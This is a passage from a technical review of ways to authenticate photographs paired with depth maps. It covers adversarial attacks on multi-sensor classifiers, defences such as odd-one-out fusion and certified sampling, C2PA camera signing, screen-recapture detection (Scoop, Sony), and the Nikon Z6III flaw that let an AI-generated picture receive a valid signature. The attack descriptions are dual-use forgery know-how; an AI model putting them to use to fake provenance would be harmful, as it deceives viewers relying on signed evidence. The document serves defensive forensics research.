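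The detector can also flag too many unaltered images if its threshold was set on images from a different source. When Yun and colleagues reset the threshold using unaltered images from each new source, the false alarm rate returned to between 4.5% and 5.4%. A similar adjustment might have kept SceneProof from flagging many of the Middlebury photographs, but it would require genuine pairs from every new camera model.

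The largest improvement came from using a classifier trained on adversarial examples, with which the system withstood 93.3% to 93.6% of the combined attacks at the 5% setting. Two older detectors also improved with such a classifier, from about 19% to 75% and 93%, so much of the gain probably comes from the training. These percentages count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and they don't measure how many more ordinary images it got wrong because of that training.

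## Training and fusion methods for several sensors

SafetyNet and similar detectors treat an RGBD image as a single input. Other defences use the fact that the image comes from two sensors. If someone alters the data from one sensor, those data should no longer agree with the data from the other. Most of this work concerns self-driving cars, which often carry more than two sensors, and the number of sensors matters to these defences.

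### What two channels cannot settle

If the photograph shows a wardrobe and the depth map shows an open doorway, someone may have replaced the depth map in a genuine capture of the wardrobe or the photograph in a genuine capture of the doorway. The resulting files are identical, so a model that receives only the files must give the same answer in both cases. It can detect that the channels disagree but can't determine which one is wrong.

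When color and depth disagree, prior knowledge can help identify which one was altered. If nine in ten attackers alter depth, a model that always labels depth as the altered channel will be right 90% of the time, until attackers change their methods. A channel may also look wrong on its own, such as a depth map that shows a wall covered in narrow pits. For cameras and radar, Zhou and colleagues recommend both checking whether the sensors agree and estimating how reliable each one is.

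A third source gives better evidence. If a second depth camera also recorded a wardrobe, the doorway is probably false. This assumes that at most one of the three sources is false and that no single alteration can change two of them.

The place-authentication system of Kawachi and Matsuura has a third source of this kind in its trusted earlier view. When they restricted their forgery classifier to depth-quality and descriptor statistics from single frames, its AUC fell from about 0.997 to 0.52, close to guessing. These figures are for an attacker who uses the wrong camera settings. If the attacker knows the right ones, the main cue left is the distance between matching points after alignment:

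r = ‖R·P + t − Q‖.

P is a point in the enrolled view, Q is the same point in the new view, and R and t are the rotation and shift that best align the two sets of points. A retrained classifier reached an AUC of 0.70 for one depth estimator and 0.82 for another against an attacker who knew the exact settings and imitated how the device rounds pixel positions. The enrolled view helps, but many forgeries still go undetected.

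### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues designed a defence for models with at least three sources. In their KITTI experiment these are the colour image, the LiDAR depth map and the stereo depth map. A separate network extracts features from each source, which gives z₁, z₂ and z₃. An "odd-one-out" network o then reads all three and returns four probabilities: that someone altered the colour image, the LiDAR map, the stereo map, or none of them. Its training minimises the average of

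−log o₄(z₁, z₂, z₃) − log o₁(z₁*, z₂, z₃) − log o₂(z₁, z₂*, z₃) − log o₃(z₁, z₂, z₃*),

where the star marks features from an adversarially altered input. The loss is small if the network recognises unaltered sets and names the right source in the altered ones.

Four small fusion networks use the same features. The network e₁ leaves out colour, e₂ leaves out LiDAR, e₃ leaves out stereo, and e₄ uses everything. The detector receives their weighted sum,

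o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄.

If the four probabilities are, say, 0.02, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.05, the combination without LiDAR gets 90% of the weight, and the LiDAR features can contribute only through the other 10%.

During training, Yang and colleagues attacked the current version of the defended model through one source at a time. They used the altered data to update the odd-one-out and fusion networks without changing the feature extractors. On KITTI, this meant training only about 3.3% of the parameters on altered data. They compared the defence with ordinary fusion and two earlier methods. The table gives the average precision for cars, from 0 to 100.

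| Model | No attack | Colour attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.58 | 3.57 |
| Ensembling layer, trained on each attack in turn | 71.4 | 3.95 | 6.83 | 9.39 |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model without the attacked source | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

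The last row shows what a perfect odd-one-out network could achieve, and the defence comes within about six points of it. The defence lowers performance on unaltered data by 2.9 points for cars. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three splits of the data, the difference was smaller than the variation between splits.

A control experiment suggests that the gain comes from identifying the altered source. Precision for cars under the LiDAR attack was 1.8 with an odd-one-out network that guessed at random.

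The defence works best when the sources contain much the same information. On KITTI, the odd-one-out network correctly recognised 96.2% of unaltered sets and identified the altered source in 93.5% to 98.2% of attacked ones. On EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos of people cooking, the three sources are the pictures, the motion between frames and the sound, which overlap much less. The rates there were 66.8% for unaltered sets and 73.4% to 88.6% for attacked ones. The model classified the action correctly in 31.4% of unaltered clips but in only 16.8% when the attacker changed the pictures, compared with 21.9% for a model that didn't use the pictures at all.

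The attacks were adaptive, since the attacker knew the whole defended model and used its gradients. The results also show no obvious sign of obfuscated gradients, because on EPIC-Kitchens, attacks transferred from single-source models did less damage than the white-box attack. But the white-box search took only ten steps. A longer search, or one that attacked the odd-one-out network as a separate target, might do more damage.

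The assumption that an attacker alters only one source is a bigger weakness. Software computes the stereo map from two pictures. If the colour input is one of them, an attacker who changes it before that step alters two of the three sources at once. *Agent-OBJ* reports that one physical object can also mislead cameras and LiDAR together. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several sources to future work.

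### Adversarial training with two sensors

Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y).

When a model uses several sensors, its designer also has to choose which ones to attack during training. Wang and colleagues compared these choices on their camera-and-LiDAR detectors. The training attacks changed colour values by up to 2 levels and moved LiDAR points by up to 0.3 m. Some versions allowed changes anywhere in the input, and others only inside the boxes around cars. The table gives the mean average precision on unaltered KITTI data.

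| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Colour | 0.411 | 0.403 |
| LiDAR | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| Both | 0.424 | 0.405 |
| Both, only inside car boxes | 0.446 | 0.428 |

Every version lost accuracy, and the loss could be much larger on the Waymo data, where training the early fusion model against colour attacks reduced its precision from 0.361 to 0.200.

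Adversarial training improved robustness surprisingly little. Early fusion trained on colour attacks became less robust to them, except at attack budgets so large that every model did badly. Late fusion gained some robustness to attacks on the whole image. Training on LiDAR attacks helped early fusion when the attacker could move all the points, but against attacks confined to cars, the model without adversarial training was more robust than any of the adversarially trained ones.

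Training on attacks against one sensor also made the models more vulnerable to attacks on the other. The effect was strongest when Wang and colleagues trained on colour attacks across the whole image and then attacked LiDAR. One possible reason is that a detector trained on unreliable colours learns to depend on depth. Part of the effect also comes from a lower score before the attack. A model that starts at 0.200 will usually score less under a weak attack than one that starts at 0.361, even if the attack barely lowers its score.

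Training on both sensors at once avoided some of these losses. Early fusion then did slightly better than the model without this training under whole-input attacks on either sensor. Late fusion still did worse than without it under colour attacks, and all the models did worse under LiDAR attacks confined to cars. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) presents this joint training as a countermeasure to the harm between sensors. That is partly fair, but Wang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't significantly improve robustness.

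Training on attacks against each sensor in turn is not enough by itself to make a model robust. The ensembling layer in the earlier table learned from unaltered data and from attacks on each source alternately, but its precision for cars stayed below 10 under every attack. The odd-one-out model also trained on attacks on each source, so the alternation probably did not cause the failure. Unlike the ensembling layer, the odd-one-out model has an explicit way to leave a source out.

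Wang and colleagues suggest that their poor results arose partly because the models overfit to an unrealistically strong attacker. After training on whole-image attacks, one detector drew a box so large that it contained a car but no longer showed where the car ended. Training on attacks confined to the car boxes almost always gave better results, even against attacks on the whole input. SceneProof has no equally natural region to choose, because a forger can edit any part of the depth map.

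A newer method, VARMAT, tries to reduce the model's sensitivity to whichever input is weakest. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

β · Σ ‖∇ L‖,

with one gradient for each input's features. An input with a large gradient contributes most to the penalty, so training reduces its influence most. On a dataset of video, speech and text, VARMAT raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 55.8% to 68.5% when they added it to a basic form of one-step adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed at about 79%.

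These attacks changed the extracted features, whereas someone with a depth file would edit the input. When the VARMAT paper tested attacks on the inputs, the same model kept only 9.6% accuracy, and with three other forms of one-step training it kept 39% to 54%. The test was harsh because the attacks could push input values outside their natural range, but the spread in accuracy is a good reason not to assume that a model robust to feature changes is also robust to edited files. None of the VARMAT datasets contains depth.

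### Guarantees for a limited number of pixels

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change its output. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) give such a proof for models with several inputs in *MMCert*. They tested it on colour images with depth maps from KITTI street scenes, where the model had to mark which pixels belong to the road.

MMCert keeps a small random sample of the colour pixels and another of the depth pixels, blanks out the rest, and runs the model on what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. An altered pixel can affect only the samples that include it, so a few altered pixels can change only a limited share of the answers.

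A hypothetical example shows how the guarantee works. An image has ten colour pixels and ten depth pixels, and each sample keeps two colour pixels and one depth pixel, so there are 450 possible samples. The model classifies 65% of them as "fake" and 35% as "real". An attacker who alters one depth pixel can affect one sample in ten. In the worst case, all of those switch from "fake" to "real", and "fake" still has a majority of 55% to 45%. Altering two depth pixels could reverse that majority, so the guarantee covers only one altered depth pixel.

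In general, let q be the probability that a random sample contains no altered pixel. If the attacker changes existing pixels without adding or deleting any, the winning label A is safe against every such attack when

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q),

apart from a tiny rounding term. Here p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. If the attacker changes r₁ of n₁ colour pixels and r₂ of n₂ depth pixels, and each sample keeps k₁ and k₂ of them,

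q = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] · [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from n.

MMCert took 100 samples of each KITTI image, which has 375 by 1,242 pixels, and kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels in each sample. It used statistical bounds on the vote shares with 99.9% confidence. For a single real-or-fake decision, these settings would allow a guarantee against about 260 altered depth pixels, or 0.06% of the map, if all 100 samples agreed. The limit for colour would be 28 pixels, because each colour pixel appears in nine times as many samples. Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore advise keeping fewer pixels from the channel that an attacker can alter more.

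It is hard to state how much accuracy MMCert loses, because the MMCert paper compares it with randomised ablation, an older certified defence adapted to two inputs, and not with an ordinary road model. MMCert did better throughout, but both methods use only a small part of the input. In the road test, the model received 1.9% of the colour pixels and 0.2% of the depth pixels at a time, and it was trained on mostly blank images because the usual training gave poor results on them. In a second test, on recognising emotions from video and sound, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of clips when an attacker could alter eight frames of each. With ten altered frames, it guaranteed none.

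The larger problem for depth-only attacks is that MMCert's guarantee covers only changes to a limited number of pixels, however large those changes are. The attacks on SceneProof can change every depth value slightly, and a forged map replaces them all, so no useful guarantee of this type covers either. MMCert also guarantees only that the label will stay the same. If the system already accepts a fake pair, this means that changing a few pixels won't get the pair rejected.

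Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, can protect against small changes to every pixel. It classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and takes the most common label. If that label has probability p under the noise, no change with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 10 cm on every depth value and p = 0.99, the L2 limit is 23 cm. Spread evenly over a 640 by 480 map, that is 0.4 mm per pixel, far below the first Kinect's depth step of 11.5 mm at 2 m. Protecting against a change of one such step at every pixel would require a σ of about 2.7 m, which would erase most of the outlines that a classifier needs to compare.

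The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that such guarantees apply most naturally to single components, such as an image encoder, and that certifying a complete fusion model remains difficult. The survey covers language models that also take images, but similar reasoning suggests that models using depth maps would be difficult to certify too.

### Recent defences and how their designers tested them

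Much of the fast-growing research on multimodal face liveness concerns physical fakes that nobody has optimised against the model. *FMA-Net* (2026) compares models on nine kinds of attack that were absent from their training, such as silicone masks and tattoos. The best model using colour and depth had an average error of 3.15%, compared with 5.16% for the best colour-only model. This error is the mean of the share of attacks accepted and the share of real faces rejected. Depth helped on average, but the error for paper glasses that cover part of the face was still 18.45%.

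Depth is of little use against some fakes, such as the three-dimensional masks cited in *DADM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions* (Chong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a liveness model to derive depth and infrared features from the colour image when those sensors are unavailable. This is useful for a phone without a depth camera, but the derived features are not an independent check because they come from the colour image.

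Several liveness models also adjust the influence of each channel. *Robust Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing with Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes a colour and depth model whose "cross-modal focal loss" changes the training signal according to each channel's confidence. The model appears to be CMFL, on which white-box attacks almost always succeeded in the *AdvFAS* tests. Using confidence in training evidently did not protect it, perhaps because an adversarial change can make a wrong answer very confident.

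Kawachi and Matsuura tested a narrow adaptive attack, in which the attacker could adjust five settings of the forged depth map: its overall scale, an added offset, the amount of noise, and the nearest and farthest distances. A search over these settings lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. The attacker did not know the exact camera settings and could not edit individual depth values.

| Defence | What the attacker may change | Did the test attack adapt to the defence? | Result without an attack |
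|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out fusion (Yang and colleagues) | One of three inputs | Yes, with ten gradient steps | Cars: 93.5 before, 90.6 after |
| Joint adversarial training (Wang and colleagues) | Colour or LiDAR points | Yes | Early fusion: 0.478 before, 0.424 after |
| MMCert | A limited number of pixels in both inputs | The proof covers every attack in the budget | No comparison with an ordinary model |
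| VARMAT | Features of video, sound and text | Yes, including attacks aimed at the weakest input | 77.9% before, 79.2% after |
| Comparison with an earlier view (Kawachi and Matsuura) | The whole depth map | Partly, through five settings | Rejects 2.8% or 9.2% of genuine queries at a threshold meant for 1% |
| Best colour-and-depth model in *FMA-Net* | The face in front of the camera | No | Included in the 3.15% average error |

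The rows can't be ranked because the tasks and budgets differ too much. In these tests, the odd-one-out model and VARMAT both improved greatly under adaptive attack, with little or no loss on unaltered data. But the odd-one-out model needs three sources, and the VARMAT team did not test depth data. *ATLAS* (2026) gives camera and LiDAR researchers a larger shared test, which simulates injecting and removing LiDAR points in Waymo driving sequences. None of these studies provides a similar test for methods that decide whether a photograph and a depth map belong together.

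### When the task is to judge the match

A car detector can sensibly give a suspect sensor less weight, because any working sensor can help find the car. This doesn't work for a match classifier, which needs both the photograph and the depth map to tell whether the pair is real.

A gate that reduces the weight of depth when it disagrees with the photograph could even help a forger. If a bedroom photograph is paired with another room's depth map, the gate might reduce the weight of depth to 5%. The final layers would then receive little more than the features of an ordinary bedroom photograph, and the classifier might accept the pair. SceneProof should instead reject pairs that strongly disagree.

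The odd-one-out network could still be useful without the fusion step, because the probability it outputs that no source was altered is already a score for how well the sources match. The KITTI rates of 93.5% and above look encouraging, but those attacks were designed to spoil the detection of cars and people. A forger would only have to raise the probability that no source was altered, and Yang and colleagues did not test such an attack. They also trained the network on small adversarial changes, not on depth maps of other scenes.

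Extra sensors would help Alice more than Bob. If her phone stored both a time-of-flight map and a stereo map, and a saboteur altered one, the system could ignore that map and check the photograph against the other. This defense assumes that only one source is false, but Bob is worried about a forger who prepares the files at home and can alter the photograph and both maps.

A model may still need to ignore parts of a genuine depth map. *Interference-Aware Frequency-Domain Fusion for Multi-Modal Saliency Detection* (2026), a paper on finding the most prominent object in a picture, argues that RGBD models must reduce the influence of depth where it is unreliable, for example on reflective surfaces. A match test could reasonably skip a window pane in the same way. But a forger could then put a hole in the depth map wherever the wardrobe and the doorway conflict, so the test would need a limit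 on how much of the map it can skip, and preferably a visible reason, such as glass, for each gap.

Adversarial training fits the task better because it keeps both channels. The designer would alter fake pairs until the classifier classified them as real, then train it to classify them as fake. Results for other RGBD and LiDAR models are not very promising. Zheng and colleagues found only a slight gain for household objects. Unlike these models, a match classifier can't avoid attacks on one channel by relying on the other. It is not known whether this difference would reduce the harm between channels that Wang and colleagues observed.

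MMCert would need to be changed before it could check whether colour and depth match. It samples colour and depth pixels independently, so with the KITTI settings only about 19 positions in the whole image would have both a colour and a depth value. A model could use such samples to compare rough shapes, but hardly the position of an edge. Sampling the same positions in both channels would fix this, although the model would then have to judge the match from scattered points.

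## Depth recorded and signed by the camera

The defences covered so far look for signs of tampering in the data. A camera can instead sign the photograph and the depth map as it takes them, so Bob's software will detect any later change to either one without having to check whether the two match. A forger then has to fool the camera, steal its key or find a fault in its firmware.

### Hashing, signing and checking

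C2PA's standard for signed file histories relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Changing one depth value from 2,000 mm to 2,001 mm changes about half of those bits. Finding a different file with the same hash should take far more computing power than anyone has.

A signature uses two matching keys. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature s from a message m. Anyone can check the result with the public key:

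s = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, s) = true or false.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) applies these tools to a photograph in six steps:

1. The camera takes the photograph, and measures depth if it can.
2. It writes statements about the file, called assertions. They include details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash of the image data.
3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a record called the claim.
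4. It signs the claim with its private key and embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the image file.
5. Bob's software checks the signature with the public key in the camera's certificate. It also checks that a trusted organisation issued the certificate and has not revoked it.
6. The software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* allows a depth map to have its own assertion, which can contain either a finished map or data for computing one later, such as a stereo pair. The depth must be measured optically, not inferred by a model from a single picture. This rule keeps out estimated maps only if the manufacturer follows it. Bob's software can check who signed a depth map, but the signature doesn't prove how the camera obtained it.

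The small edits to depth that fooled SceneProof's classifier don't work against a hash. A classifier's score rises gradually as an attacker improves the map, but a hash check gives no sign of progress because it fails whether one pixel changes by 1 mm or the whole map is replaced. Sabotage also becomes less effective, because if someone alters Alice's depth map on its way to Bob, his software will report the change and he can ask her to send it again.

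Legitimate edits also change the hash, so editing programs that support the standard add a signed record of their own. They can also remove some earlier assertions if they record the removal. The standard forbids removing the list of edits or the content hashes, but it doesn't protect depth maps in the same way. A forger could therefore delete a depth map that would expose the fake. Bob should treat a missing map as missing evidence, even if every remaining signature is valid.

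A file can also lose its signed record when software strips its metadata. An unsigned photograph may therefore be genuine, but signing helps Bob only if he doesn't accept unsigned pairs as proof.

The certificates follow X.509, a standard also used to secure websites (C2PA, 2025). They identify the signer but don't show that the scene in front of the lens was what it appeared to be.

### Photographing a screen

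Recapture means photographing a screen or print so that a fake picture gains a genuine camera's record. In an example from *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025), someone photographs a scene that includes a wallet, removes the wallet with editing software and shows the result on a television. A signing camera then photographs the television, and its signature is valid because the camera did take that picture.

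The fake can also fill only part of the frame. A person might stand in front of a large screen showing a famous place, and the signed photograph would seem to prove they had been there.

Liu and colleagues tested whether people notice recaptures by showing 16 photographs to each of 43 students at their university. Eight were originals and eight were recaptures from large, high-quality televisions. Each participant sat alone at a laptop with a 14-inch screen, read definitions of both kinds and then labelled each photograph. They were right 50.15% of the time (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 54.4%), which is indistinguishable from guessing.

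The participants correctly identified 44.2% of the recaptures. The paper also gives a false positive rate of 56.1%, but that would make overall accuracy only 44%, which is lower than the paper reports. The reported accuracy fits if 56.1% is instead the share of originals that participants judged correctly. In that case, they called about 44% of both the recaptures and the originals "recaptured".

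Ordinary viewers would probably do no better, because nobody would have told them to look for recaptures. A specialist with the full-size file might do better. Earlier detectors look for moiré, the faint interference pattern that a screen's pixels can leave in a photograph. However, Liu and colleagues point out that many of these detectors need training on the exact display model, and that a fake can also be projected or printed.

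### How Scoop compares two depth maps

Scoop uses a phone's time-of-flight sensor to measure depth when the phone takes the photograph, and stores the depth map with the signed record. It also estimates depth from the colours, using a model called Depth Pro, and looks for places where the estimated and measured depths disagree. A test for flatness would not be enough, because walls and floors are flat too.

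The method depends on a mistake that depth estimators make. Liu and colleagues photographed a television showing a real scene. The estimators predicted a flat surface when the television's frame was visible, but when the frame was out of view, every model they tried predicted the depth of the scene on the screen. The sensor measured a flat screen in both cases.

Comparing the two maps pixel by pixel would produce many false alarms, because estimated distances are often wrong even when the shapes are right. Scoop converts both maps into sets of points in space and divides the measured points into continuous surfaces. It then tests each surface against the estimated points for the same pixels, and stops as soon as one test finds a match:

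1. Do the estimated points also form a single surface?
2. If not, does the largest piece cover most of the area, for example 90%?
3. If not, can rotation and shifting bring the two shapes into close agreement?

For the third test, Scoop uses an algorithm that repeatedly pairs nearby points and moves one shape to reduce the distances between them. This algorithm can settle on a bad fit, so Scoop also compares descriptions of the two shapes if the remaining error is large. Scoop highlights in red any surface that fails all three tests, and the viewer decides what the mismatch means.

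Suppose a screen 1.5 m away shows a bedroom with a bed in front of a wall. The sensor measures one continuous surface, but the estimator finds two, with the bed at 2 m and the wall at 4 m. If the wall covers 60% of the picture, the second test fails, and no rotation can make the flat screen's depth match that of the separate bed and wall. Scoop therefore highlights the whole picture. A bare wall would pass the first test because both maps show a single surface.

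This approach also handles the poster on a bedroom wall fairly well. If the poster's edges are visible, the estimated depth should be flat and match the sensor's. If Alice moves so close that the poster's landscape fills the frame, Scoop should flag the photograph. Liu and colleagues would call it a misleading recapture because viewers can't tell that it shows a print. The photograph becomes an attack only if someone made the content to deceive viewers.

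### Accuracy and failures

Liu and colleagues tested Scoop on 122 scenes, which they describe as 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes, after tuning it on separate pictures. The recaptures used three televisions of 65 to 85 inches, a projector, life-size cardboard figures of people and a cardboard face. The team recorded every scene with an iPhone 14 Pro, whose depth sensor times the light directly, and a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, whose depth sensor measures the light's phase.

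| Phone | Depth resolution for photographs | Recaptures detected | Ordinary scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 768 × 432 | 94.81% | 0.02% (probably a misprint for about 2%) |
| iPhone, reduced resolution | 320 × 180 | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Samsung | 310 × 205 | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The 0.02% false alarm rate can't be right, because a single false alarm in 44 scenes would be 2.3%. The other percentages fit 77 recaptures and 45 ordinary scenes slightly better than the stated 78 and 44. For example, 73 out of 77 is 94.81%, and 8 out of 45 is 17.78%. One false alarm in 45 is 0.022 as a fraction, so the paper probably printed 0.02 with a percent sign by mistake. With only 45 scenes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

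If recaptures are rare, even a 2% false alarm rate can mean that most flagged photographs are ordinary. If 10 of every 1,000 photographs Bob receives are recaptures, the iPhone version would flag about 9 of them and 22 ordinary photographs. With the Samsung's error rates, it would flag about 7 recaptures and 176 ordinary photographs. Scoop therefore makes more sense as a warning, as Liu and colleagues intend, than as a way to decide automatically whether a photograph is a recapture.

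Reducing the resolution of the iPhone's depth maps raised its false alarm rate to the Samsung's level, so low resolution may explain most of the Samsung's false alarms. Many of these occurred in scenes full of flat surfaces, where the estimated map contained fine detail that the coarser measured map lacked. Low resolution doesn't explain why the Samsung missed so many recaptures, since the iPhone still detected 90.91% of recaptures with similarly coarse maps.

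The Samsung did especially badly with reflective screens and with scenes that mixed displays, cardboard figures and real objects. In the mixed scenes, it detected fewer than half as many recaptures as the iPhone. Reflected light can reach its sensor by several paths, which distorts the measured distance. The phone also lacked a factory calibration between its depth and colour cameras, so Liu and colleagues had to align them by hand.

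On the 16 photographs from the study with people, the iPhone version caught all eight recaptures and wrongly flagged one original. The Samsung version caught seven and also flagged one original.

The better depth map added 648 KB to each iPhone photograph, or about 27% on average. Comparing the maps took an average of 69 seconds on a server processor, while the reduced map took 3 seconds, but Liu and colleagues had not optimised the comparison software for speed. On the Samsung, recording depth raised the energy used for a photograph by 56%.

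Scoop can't detect some kinds of recapture. The phones' sensors measured out to only about 8 m, although a screen would have to be very large to look convincing from farther away. Like other depth checks, Scoop also misses recaptures of flat subjects, such as a contract with altered wording. A three-dimensional model with a false surface could also go undetected, because the measured and estimated shapes would agree.

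Liu and colleagues suggest that Scoop would probably detect miniatures, because the third test allows rotation and shifting but no change of size. However, a surface reaches that test only if it fails the first two, which don't measure size. The walls of a doll's house could pass the first test because each wall is continuous in both maps. A direct check of distances would be more reliable for miniatures, but would have to allow for the estimator's errors of scale.

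### Attacks that Scoop did not face

Liu and colleagues assume that the camera is trustworthy and that nobody can change the signed file undetected, so they did not test altered depth maps. They also did not try to deceive the phones' time-of-flight sensors, which would require a different method from the shifted dots used in *DepthFake*.

Scoop depends heavily on the signature. Without it, a forger could attach an estimated depth map. Scoop would then compare two estimates of the same picture, which would probably agree more closely than a genuine measurement and an estimate do.

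Even if the camera signs its depth recording, a forger can attack the estimator through the picture on the screen. Small colour changes can make an estimator return a chosen depth map, and if that map were flat, Scoop would find no mismatch. The changes would have to survive being displayed and photographed again. It may also be difficult to make an estimator return a flat map for a picture of a furnished room. Liu and colleagues did not test this attack, so their detection rates apply only to recaptures not optimised against Scoop.

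A forger may not need to optimise anything, because the iPhone version missed about 1 recapture in 19 and Liu and colleagues have released the software. The forger could test recaptures at home until one passed.

### Sony's signed depth

Sony sells a system that adds depth to signed photographs from its professional cameras. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a signature alone can't distinguish a real subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor. The cameras therefore also record depth, which Sony's verification service uses to check for a photograph of a photograph or a video of a video.

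Sony's cameras capture the image and depth on one sensor along a single light axis. This should avoid the alignment problem that hampered the Samsung phone, because the colours and distances share a viewpoint. The shared viewpoint may also make the depth measurement harder to falsify without visibly affecting the photograph. Sony does not explain how the sensor measures depth. It may compare light from opposite sides of the lens, as many autofocus systems do, but that method would have trouble with blank surfaces.

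The system also adds a time from Sony's server, because a photographer can change the camera's own clock. For still images, it can mark the areas modified since capture.

Bob can't run the depth check himself unless he subscribes to Sony's paid verification site, which is for news organisations. In 2025, Sony introduced Camera Verify, which lets a news organisation publish a link to the results. Sony's sample report shows the photograph beside its depth map, with a note that the system detected three-dimensional data. Bob can look at the depth map, but he still relies on Sony's software for the verdict. This is quite far from SceneProof's original aim of a proof that works automatically for anyone with a camera.

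Sony has also extended signing to video. As of May 2026, its list of supported cameras had ten models for still images and eleven for video. The additional video model, the PXW-Z300, signs its recordings but does not support the depth check, so a valid signature from it does not rule out a video of a screen. Sony listed a new version of the whole system in June 2026, but in August it still described Camera Verify on its website as a beta with no guarantee of an official release.

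Sony supplies a free certificate but warns that it doesn't guarantee a valid C2PA signature. Applications that need that guarantee require a certificate from an issuer on C2PA's trusted list. Sony's own signature is separate and proprietary, and Sony doesn't say on its website whether the depth data follow C2PA's depth-map format.

Sony calls the depth check highly accurate, but neither of its product pages gives an error rate, a description of the test scenes or the result of any attack, so readers can't compare it with Scoop. The missing figures also matter for genuine photographs, because news pictures often show documents, posters or distant crowds, where even a correct depth map may show little variation in depth.

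### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

A faulty camera can put a valid signature on a false picture. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced a signing service for its Z6III camera. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture taken by another camera. Nikon suspended the service and later withdrew every certificate it had issued.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. He converted the picture into Nikon's raw file format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate. He then used the signing camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The camera signed the result, an exact digital copy of the AI picture.

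The camera signed data that had not come through its lens, so Horshack didn't need to steal a key or break the hash. The later steps worked as intended. The incident didn't involve a depth map. If the camera had measured depth during the last exposure, the map might have shown whatever was in front of the lens instead of a cockpit. Comparing the map with the image could then have exposed the fake, unless the firmware had also copied depth from the inserted file.

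Withdrawing the certificates did not immediately solve the problem. The suspension stopped new cameras from receiving certificates, but existing users could keep signing pictures as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's online service. C2PA's standard lets checking tools see whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, but the available tools didn't check this by default. Horshack's pictures failed when he turned the check on, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to make it the default.

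The withdrawal also affected honest photographers. In an email quoted by PetaPixel, Nikon told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of origin. Nikon had little choice, because the fault had been there since the launch and nobody could tell from a signature which pictures had been made by exploiting it. If Alice had used the service during those days, she would have lost her proof too.

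### What signing stops

The table assumes that Bob requires a valid signature covering both the photograph and the depth map, and that his software checks for revoked certificates.

| Attack | Does the signature stop it? | What else could help? |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the stored depth map | Yes | – |
| Replacement of the stored map with an estimated one | Yes | – |
| Change to the data before the camera signs them | No | Signing inside the sensor module |
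| Stolen private key | No | Revoking the certificate once someone discovers the theft |
| Flawed firmware | No | An update and revoked certificates |
| Photograph of a screen or print | No | Comparing measured depth with the picture |
| False light or a scratched lens that deceives the sensor | No | A sensor that is harder to deceive, or a second one |
| Real objects staged to mislead | No | Evidence from outside the file |

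A stolen key is especially serious because it also defeats the depth comparison. The forger could sign a rendered room together with its own depth map, and the two would match. Sony keeps its keys in a hardware chip, which should make them hard to steal. But an attacker who can feed false data to the chip does not need to steal the key, and Horshack managed something similar through a menu option on an ordinary camera.

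With a sound camera, the forger has to work with the physical scene. They can choose a picture to show on a screen, shine light at the sensor or build a convincing set, but they can't adjust each depth value separately. This rules out the precise depth-only attacks on SceneProof. But staging a scene, for example with an actor in a mask, needs no technical skill, and the camera signs the result like any other photograph.
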